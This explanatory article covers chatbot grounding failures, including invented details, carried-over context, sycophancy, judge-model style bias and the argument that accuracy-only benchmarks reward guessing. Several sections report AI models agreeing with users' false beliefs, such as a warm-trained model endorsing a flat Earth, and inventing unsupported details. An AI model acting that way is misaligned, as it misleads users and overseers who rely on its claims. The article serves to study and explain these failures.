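# Invented details and carried-over context in chatbot answers

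## What does it mean for a chatbot's answer to be grounded?

Chatbots answer typed messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Their answers read fluently even when nothing supports them, which makes some mistakes hard to spot. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

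An answer is grounded when its claims are based on the facts or on material relevant to the request. A claim based on neither is a grounding failure. The birthdays were *invented details*, meaning specific names, dates, numbers, quotations, sources or actions that a model makes up. *Carryover* is a different failure, in which content or structure from an earlier task, often correct there, appears in an answer where it is irrelevant. People usually call made-up content "hallucination", though researchers' definitions of that word conflict.

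### How a reply is put together

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that means "stop". Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Control tokens mark who sent each message, and the model continues the sequence. If a developer leaves out the control token that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

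That sequence contains a lot besides the user's question. In the harmony format, which OpenAI documents for its openly released gpt-oss models, a system message gives things like the current date, and a developer message carries the product builder's instructions. Then come the user's messages, the model's own messages and the output of any tools. Before the user types anything, Anthropic's coding assistant loads core instructions that the user never sees (4,200 tokens in the documentation's example), followed by notes the model wrote to itself in previous sessions. Stored notes like these can introduce errors of their own. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) lists the common ways documents are added: someone loads them whole at the start of the chat, a search system inserts snippets as needed, or the model fetches them with a tool.

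All of this together is the *provided context*. The model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training and holds in its weights (the numbers that training adjusted). Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on.

The model keeps nothing of the conversation from one reply to the next. OpenAI calls each text request "independent and stateless", so the software has to send the earlier messages again to continue a chat. With the user's tenth message, the model normally receives the previous nine and its own nine replies. Anthropic states that earlier turns stay in the context in full, although a chat application may drop the oldest ones when space runs out. OpenAI's format discards the model's private reasoning after the final answer, with an exception for tool use. Developers can add steps that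 compress or clear old material, and *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares ways to do this.

The harmony format has control tokens for the start and end of a message, for a tool call and for the end of a reply, but none for the end of a task. When a user turns from a spreadsheet to a letter, the spreadsheet stays in the sequence like any other earlier text. Unless somebody removes it, the model has to infer from the wording alone that it no longer matters.

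Nor does any step in the loop compare a claim with a source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, write the probability of the next token as

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, Q)$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, $C$ is the supplied passage and $Q$ is the question. The weights determine the function $P$ itself, so both sources of knowledge feed into one number. In the paper's illustration the passage is about "Paris 2024" while the model's training favours "Tokyo", and whichever gets more probability tends to come out. One can estimate how much the passage counts by running the model with and without it and measuring how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. A developer can attach a fact-checker or a search tool, but search results enter as more tokens in the same sequence.

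Kalai and colleagues' analysis of why errors arise does not rely on next-word prediction, and they point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. It is therefore too early to conclude that word-by-word prediction causes the errors.

### Faithfulness and factuality

*Faithfulness* is agreement with the provided context, and *factuality* is agreement with the world. An answer can have either without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a one-line document in which the most recent Summer Olympics was in 2024 and took place on Mars. The year is right but the place is wrong, so four short answers can cover every combination of faithfulness and factuality.

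| Answer | Faithful to the document? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The games were in 2024. | Yes | Yes |
| The games were on Mars. | Yes | No |
| The games were in Paris. | No | Yes |
| The games were in Cape Town. | No | No |

"Cape Town" is clearly a grounding failure, since neither the document nor the facts support it. Whether "Mars" or "Paris" is the better answer depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks where the games took place *according to the document* should get "Mars", ideally with a warning that the document looks wrong. Someone who just wants to know where the games were should get "Paris". The mistake in the "Mars" answer comes from the document, and a model that silently corrected it would be a poor tool for an editor checking that document for errors, for example.

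Bang and colleagues add a case without a source document. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 states that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By late 2024 this was false, though still consistent with the training data. They call this a factuality problem rather than a hallucination, because they define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. Zhang and colleagues call both kinds of error hallucination, and distinguish "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination". The distinction matters in practice because declining to answer keeps a model from inventing details but doesn't update its information, while a recent document can enable it to name the right city.

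### Intrinsic, extrinsic and "grounding"

The older terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* come from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some by journalists and some by four computer systems. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if the summary misrepresented information in the article, and *extrinsic* if it added information that a reader could not infer from the article. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were false. The systems are now obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest, but the terms are still used, although their meanings have changed.

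| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents what the document says | Adds what the document does not support |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input, or unsupported by it | Inconsistent with the training data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or reality |

One of the BBC articles was about a candidate for mayor of London. A system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, though the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues would call "2016" an extrinsic hallucination that happens to be factual. The definitions in *HalluLens*, read literally, make it an intrinsic hallucination, since the input does not support it. Under the definitions Kalai and colleagues use, it is not a hallucination, because it contradicts nothing. Anyone comparing two published hallucination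 rates therefore needs to know which definition each one used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition also directly shapes what is measured by benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the newer split, between faithfulness and factuality, confuses the source of an error with the standard used to judge it. The objection is fair as a warning, because calling an answer "unfaithful" doesn't tell us whether the model misread the text or ignored it.

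To settle what counts as a hallucination, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone using the word state three assumptions. The reference world is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database, the real world or the web page an automated agent is looking at. The view is the part of that world the model can access. The conflict policy determines which source prevails when sources disagree. Each claim in the answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who works on general knowledge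 questions might not. Each is right relative to their own reference world, which is the supplied sentence for the first and the real world for the second.

"Grounding" also has several meanings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five. Words can be grounded in the things they refer to, in sensory and motor experience, in their relations to other words, in the shared understanding of two speakers, or in a store of information. The last, which they call epistemic grounding, is the closest to what people mean when they complain that a chatbot's answer is ungrounded. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) notes that language engineers mostly use the word for linking text to a knowledge base or an image, while cognitive scientists use it for building common ground in conversation. Roig uses it more narrowly, for a model's ability to find facts that are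 in its documents. In his tests of 33 models, ones that did this well could still fabricate facts that were not there.

### A thank-you note with three faults

The following case is constructed. A shop worker spends half an hour with a chatbot on a stock spreadsheet that has its totals in column D. The spreadsheet is finished. The worker then asks, in the same chat, for a short thank-you note to Tom, a colleague who covered a shift. The chatbot produces this:

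> Tom, you're a star! Thank you so much for covering my shift on Saturday and for keeping an eye on the totals in column D.

"Saturday" is an invented detail. The worker never named a day, and no document in the chat contains a rota. Perhaps the shift did fall on a Saturday, and the note is right by luck. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Liu and colleagues' definition is more lenient. If the reference world is what the worker typed, the claim is unknown, and unknown claims do not automatically count as hallucinations. The lenient reading is not much use to the worker, because Tom knows which day he worked.

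"The totals in column D" is carryover. The column exists, and the chatbot may have described it correctly twenty minutes earlier, but nobody said that Tom had anything to do with it. A crude faithfulness check that only looked for the answer's words in the provided context would flag "Saturday" but let "column D" through, because the spreadsheet is in the context. The spreadsheet isn't relevant to the note, so grounding has to mean support from the material that bears on the request, not from just anything in the context.

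The gushing is a tone problem. An editor could cut the exclamation marks and one "endlessly", but the claims about Tom and the shift would stay the same, and the thanks would still be for the wrong things.

### When filling a gap is legitimate

Many requests require a chatbot to add details. Maynez and colleagues say that open-ended writing, such as a story, requires a model to hallucinate. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), whether an addition counts as hallucination likewise depends on the task and on how much the user expects the output to go beyond the input. If the shop worker had asked for a comic story about a heroic colleague, "Saturday" would be fine, and so would an invented argument over column D. But fiction can still get facts wrong. If the worker asked for a story set on a Tuesday, a Saturday shift would be unfaithful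 to the request, just as it would be wrong to say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Oxford.

Groundedness is harder to define for summaries. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a summary may contain true facts from outside the document. They thought it may if the additions are correct and improve the summary, and they gave the example of a sports report that draws on knowledge of the game. The BBC journalist's own summary of the mayoral article also included "2016", and few readers would object to that. But a lawyer who wants to know exactly what a contract says would object to any addition, even a true one, so whether additions are acceptable depends on the task.

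When a chatbot is writing a letter to a real person, it can handle a missing fact honestly. It can leave a blank for the day, or write only "covering my shift", which is all the worker asked for. It can also guess Saturday and add a line above the note saying that the day is a guess and that the worker should correct it if needed. The guess has no more support than before, but it is no longer presented as something the worker said, and the worker, the only person who can check it, knows to do so. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to keep this distinction when they break an answer into claims, and not to treat "X is likely true" as "X is true".

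## How does a grounding failure differ from a problem of tone?

A tone problem is in how an answer is written, such as excessive enthusiasm or length, while a grounding failure is in what the answer claims. The two often occur together, as in the thank-you note to Tom, and a user who dislikes the answer can easily complain about the wrong one. You can tell them apart with two edits.

Two separate edits to an answer can show whether a fault is a grounding failure or a tone problem. The first changes the tone but keeps every claim, and any fault that remains is a grounding failure. The second corrects the claims but keeps the tone, and any fault that remains is a tone problem. An answer can have both kinds of fault, so it is worth making both edits even when one has already revealed a fault.

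Reworded flatly, the note reads "Tom, thank you for covering my shift on Saturday and for keeping an eye on the totals in column D." This version isn't gushing, but it still contains both grounding failures, the invented day and the carried-over column. Correcting the claims instead gives "Tom, you're a star! Thank you so much for covering my shift." The exclamation mark remains, and whether it is a fault depends on how the worker normally talks to Tom.

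The editor has to know which phrases contain factual claims. "You're a star" contains hardly any, and no one would ask for evidence of it. "You saved the whole stock count" is similar praise, but it also contains a claim about the stock count, which a flat rewording would have to keep.

### Certainty, agreement and layout

Suppose the chatbot had told the worker, "The shift was definitely on Saturday." It would be claiming both that the shift was on Saturday and, with the word "definitely", that the evidence for this is strong. Neither claim is grounded, because there is no evidence. If the chat had contained a draft rota with Tom down for Saturday, the day would have some support and only "definitely" would be ungrounded. Softening that word would then fix the answer without changing what it claims about the shift, which is why people usually mistake overconfidence for a tone problem.

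Some confident phrases are plainly claims. "I checked the rota" describes an action, and if the chatbot didn't open a rota, that action is an invented detail, however modest the sentence sounds. If a leaflet says that a drug "may" help and the chatbot summarises this as "will" help, it has changed the claim about the drug.

Agreement with a user's false belief is another hard case. Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for both excessive agreement and flattery, so it covers grounding failures as well as problems of tone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. The wrong answer and the compliment are separate faults, because either could be removed without changing the other.

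Vennemeyer and colleagues wanted to know whether false agreement and praise also come apart inside a model. They used simple sums and factual statements for which the model gave the right answer when they asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain a wrong one. For each behaviour they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to the next token) over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction $w$. Adding a multiple of it to the activations $h$ while the model runs,

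$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

pushes the model towards the behaviour if $\alpha$ is positive and away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, pushing on false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across the model's layers, while the other behaviours moved by about 1 point at most. Pushing on praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by less than half a point. The separation was rougher in a smaller Llama model, where a 38.8-point change in praise came with a change of 7.9 points in another behaviour.

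Agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one also had different directions. In Qwen3-30B, their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. Training away sycophancy by removing compliments may leave the false agreement in place, and suppressing agreement in general may suppress it where the user is right. The evidence is weaker for praise than for agreement, because the researchers wrote the praise into the answers themselves and did not test flattery as it occurs in ordinary chats.

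False agreement can match the provided context, because that context includes the user's message. If a user asks what 18 − 12 is and guesses 5, the reply "the answer is 5" matches their guess. But the user is asking for the result of the subtraction, and their guess doesn't support a claim about arithmetic. It would support the reply if they had asked the chatbot to repeat what they had just said.

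Praise can also contain unsupported claims. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper from the same group, found that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has contributed. "This business plan is ready for investors" is a claim about the plan, and stating it in a neutral tone would not make it any better supported.

Layout can also carry over from earlier tasks. Suppose the note to Tom comes back as a two-column table because every answer in the past half hour was a table. Although this is carryover, moving the same words into two plain sentences fixes it completely, so the test counts it as a tone problem. The test sorts faults by what would fix them, and two faults with the same origin can need different fixes. If the table also had a row for hours worked and the chatbot had filled in "8", that number would still be an invented detail after the move into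 prose. A layout can also imply a claim, as when a numbered list of causes suggests that somebody has put them in order.

### Readers and graders mix the two up

The test requires people to separate manner from claims, and experiments suggest that they are not very good at it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond authoritatively and persuasively, or to use more or less complex language. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in 1,500 of the texts, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because the models' instructions might have changed the real number of errors, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves.

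| Instruction about manner | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude texts in which the model refused the task. Crowdworkers judged the assertive texts the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. Crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of it in the assertive ones.

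The researchers concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The 300 texts were also split across five instructions, leaving only about sixty for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to dismiss. The models are from 2023 and well out of date, but the experiment tested readers, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with evaluators getting worse at recognising errors as chatbot answers became more fluent and plausible.

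An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to carryover. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of an answer, which then affects every specific judgement. A user who calls an off-topic answer "made up" may be doing the same thing.

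Developers increasingly use language models, called *judge models*, to grade other models' answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested one judge model with changes very similar to the two edits. They took a fine-tuned Llama model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. In one version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every answer in an obnoxious, irritating tone, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. In another, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by replacing a condition that always holds with one that never does.

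The sarcastic version, which kept the original's claims, scored 96% lower than the original, while the false version scored 13% lower. A version that GPT-4o-mini compressed as far as possible, also with its claims intact, scored 63% lower. This judge therefore lowered the score far more for bad style than for a false claim.

The effects of sarcasm and error are hard to compare, however, because the sarcasm ran through the whole of each answer, while the error was a single fact in an otherwise correct text. The figures also come from one model's answers and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers chose because of its cost. For a related question, they asked four models to mark style, correctness and other qualities separately. The style marks correlated almost perfectly with the overall mark (0.999, against 0.88 for correctness). That is weaker evidence, since a model that writes well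 may also get more facts right.

In a more recent comparison, *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the markdown, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was closer to neutral. Two people also judged 30 of the pairs, to test whether the markdown was simply easier to read. They chose the markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the judges' preference for formatting was also much stronger than their preference for longer answers or for whichever answer came first, two biases that have had far more attention. Such a judge might even score a thank-you note higher for containing a table that doesn't belong there.

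### Training for manner can change the claims

Manner affects how people and models judge an answer, and it may also affect which claims the model makes in the first place. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy of each reply, and they checked 50 of the rewrites. In effect, they applied the rewording edit to a whole training set. They then trained five models on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

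The models answered 500 general knowledge questions (TriviaQA), 500 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories, both before and after this training. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. After warm training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is higher than any of these averages.

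The gap grew when the user mentioned feelings. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. If the user also stated a false belief, the warm models were more likely to endorse it. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

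Any further training can damage a model, whatever its style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, a difference that was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. Warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warm training on errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less regular effect.

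Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that the right comparison is with a model trained on the same conversations in their original wording, neither warm nor cold. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size (15,870 conversations) and trained three small open models on it. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the tests the two papers share. In each cell, the first figure is for training on the original wording and the second is for training on the warm version.

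| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MASK | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Warm training did worse than training on the original wording in only four of the twelve comparisons, and in two of those by a single point. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between long, meandering training chats and short test questions.

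The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The models that Shi and colleagues trained had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the cold control covered only larger ones. In the *Nature* paper, only the smallest model lost general knowledge on a standard multiple-choice test, so any retraining may harm small models more. The scoring also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues graded the models' written replies, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a warm manner may do little harm when the whole answer is a choice between options. Their main text doesn't discuss the cold-trained models.

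Another of their experiments suggests that warmth itself does some harm, at least when a model applies it to everything. Using a smaller training set built from tasks like those in the tests removed most of the general damage, but three models trained on uniformly warm replies still lost 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. When the tone varied with the task (direct for mathematics, firm for false beliefs, warm for emotional support), two of the models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. The experiment had no neutral version of this set for comparison.

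Experiments that changed only the instructions gave broadly similar results, with exceptions. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm only about emotional content gave the highest score of all. The blanket instruction halved Llama's score on medical reasoning but raised its score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, probably because the long prompt also encouraged it to work through the problem. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters of varying agreeableness, and nine of the models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. Most models, however, were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none.

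The two edits still work as a way to diagnose a finished answer, because an editor can change the manner of a text while keeping its claims fixed. But a model that has learned a new manner writes each answer from scratch, so its claims can change too.

### Asking for a humbler tone

A user who gets a confident wrong answer will often ask the chatbot to be less sure of itself, which is the wrong request if the fault is one of grounding. The chatbot can comply by writing "I believe the shift may have been on Saturday", but the day is still invented. The hedge at least marks the day as a guess. Hedging doesn't fix the other fault in the note, and "Thank you, I think, for keeping an eye on the totals in column D" is worse than the original.

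A request for humility can change the content of a model's answers as well as add hedges. With the cautious instruction in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the researchers counted factual errors in 12.5% of texts, down from 20.3%. The texts tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. The models also refused in 24% of cases, up from 3.5%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and offered to explain regular gin, although it had produced a recipe without the instruction. The request therefore removed a good deal of useful content along with some false claims.

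The remaining errors now come with a disclaimer, but that doesn't help a reader find them if the true statements around them have disclaimers too. The shop worker would do better to point out the specific errors by telling the chatbot that nobody mentioned a day and that the spreadsheet has nothing to do with Tom. The chatbot can then remove both details and leave the rest of the note as warm as the worker likes.

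## Why do training and testing lead models to guess?

A chatbot that writes "Saturday" when nobody has named a day could have left the day out. Kalai and colleagues, who put the birthday question to a model, proposed an explanation for such guesses in a September 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version with new experiments, appeared in *Nature* the following April. They argue that a model trained only to imitate text will make some factual errors even if all the text is true. They think later training fails to remove these errors because the tests developers use to compare models give more marks for a guess than for "I don't know". Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

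The argument is about invented details and barely applies to carried-over context. Column D was already in the chat, so the chatbot didn't have to guess it.

### Errors from error-free text

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to match the statistics of a huge collection of text. The result is a *base model*. *Post-training* turns the base model into a chatbot, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and automatic rewards. The mathematical part of the argument applies only to base models.

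False statements in the training text cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues wanted to show that errors would arise without them. This needs a proof because some models never make errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites true documents from its training data. But both fail at the aim of pretraining, which is to match the language as a whole. A model that matched it perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take an unrealistic amount of text.

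The proof compares writing with a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Half the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. For each item the question is "Is it valid?" A base model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, the answer counts as yes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

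$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "is it valid?" items that it gets wrong. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the difference between the share of training text above the probability threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

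The factor of two comes from the way the test can go wrong. If the model gives a false text a probability above the threshold, the test accepts it. That text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it at least twice as often as that. If the model gives some valid texts too little probability, the test rejects them. A calibrated model puts as much of its output below the threshold as the training data has there. Valid texts below the threshold each have a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

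Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, further training could still improve the model's fit to the training data by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold together. Similarly, a weather forecaster who predicts rain too often can improve by slightly lowering every forecast chance of rain.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model must state people's birthdays, none of which were in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. For simplicity, "I don't know" is not an option. Every statement then has the same probability, just under the threshold, so the test rejects them all. It correctly rejects the false birthdays but also rejects the true ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. The bound then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual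 error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling and grammar from many examples because they follow patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. It can therefore state a birthday reliably only if that birthday was in the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts of this kind the training data lacks by using the ones that appear in it exactly once.

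The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about one in five. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday facts will be new to the model, and a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

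The "about" hides some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that appear once, $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday) and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the corrections reduce 20% to 18%. With one million they reduce it to about 8%, so the simple rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about $s$, which means that nobody could raise the bound by much.

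The bound also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it comes up in the training data. Real users may ask more about their coworkers than about Einstein, and Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a model that imitates the text learns to answer as often as the text does.

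Rarity can't explain every error. Scholars mention a published article in many places, such as reference lists, web pages and CVs, so relatively few articles should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give letter counting as another example of a task that a model is poorly suited to, since a chatbot processes tokens, not letters. An older kind of model, which predicted each word from the previous two, had to continue "She was out of…" and "He was out of…" the same way, so it chose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

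None of this makes errors inevitable in a chatbot, because a model can abstain, as Kalai and colleagues point out in a summary for general readers. A chatbot that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person no longer matches its training text, so $\delta$ in the formula grows and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Post-training could in principle produce such a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly hasn't because of the way developers score tests.

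### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.6 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns zero. Even guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. But if a wrong answer loses 3 points, the 60% guess averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

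In general, if the chance of being right is $q$ and an error costs $L$ points, a guess is worth $q - (1-q)L$. This is more than zero when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

so a test-taker should answer only when its confidence is above $t$. Solving for the penalty gives $L = t/(1-t)$, which lets an examiner choose the confidence to require and work out the penalty from it.

| Penalty for an error | Worth guessing above | Value of a guess at 60% confidence |
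|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for abstaining, one for a correct answer and none for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty scheme.

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, but the tests that AI developers report rarely do. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench, which uses judge models to score replies to real chats from 1 to 10, gave any credit for "I don't know". Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply still scores lower (3 or 4) than a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations (5 or 6).

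They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by 4.6 percentage points, but its error rate is 56 percentage points higher. Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would therefore put GPT-5-mini ahead. When told that there was no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

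This example also weakens the incentive argument. OpenAI built GPT-5-mini after o4-mini and released it even though it was less accurate on this test, so right-or-nothing marking evidently doesn't force developers to train models that guess. Kalai and colleagues state that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but their review shows only how the tests are marked, and they don't measure how much the marking influenced any particular model's training.

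### Putting the marking scheme in the question

If a test doesn't state its penalty for errors, a model can't adjust how cautiously it answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, in which each question states how many points an error or an abstention is worth. The same model can then guess on a quiz and abstain on a question about the load limit of a lift. They suggest adding these instructions to the main benchmarks, because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

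In February 2026 they tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". Each cell of the table shows the average SimpleQA score without the safeguard, followed by the average with it.

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
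|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

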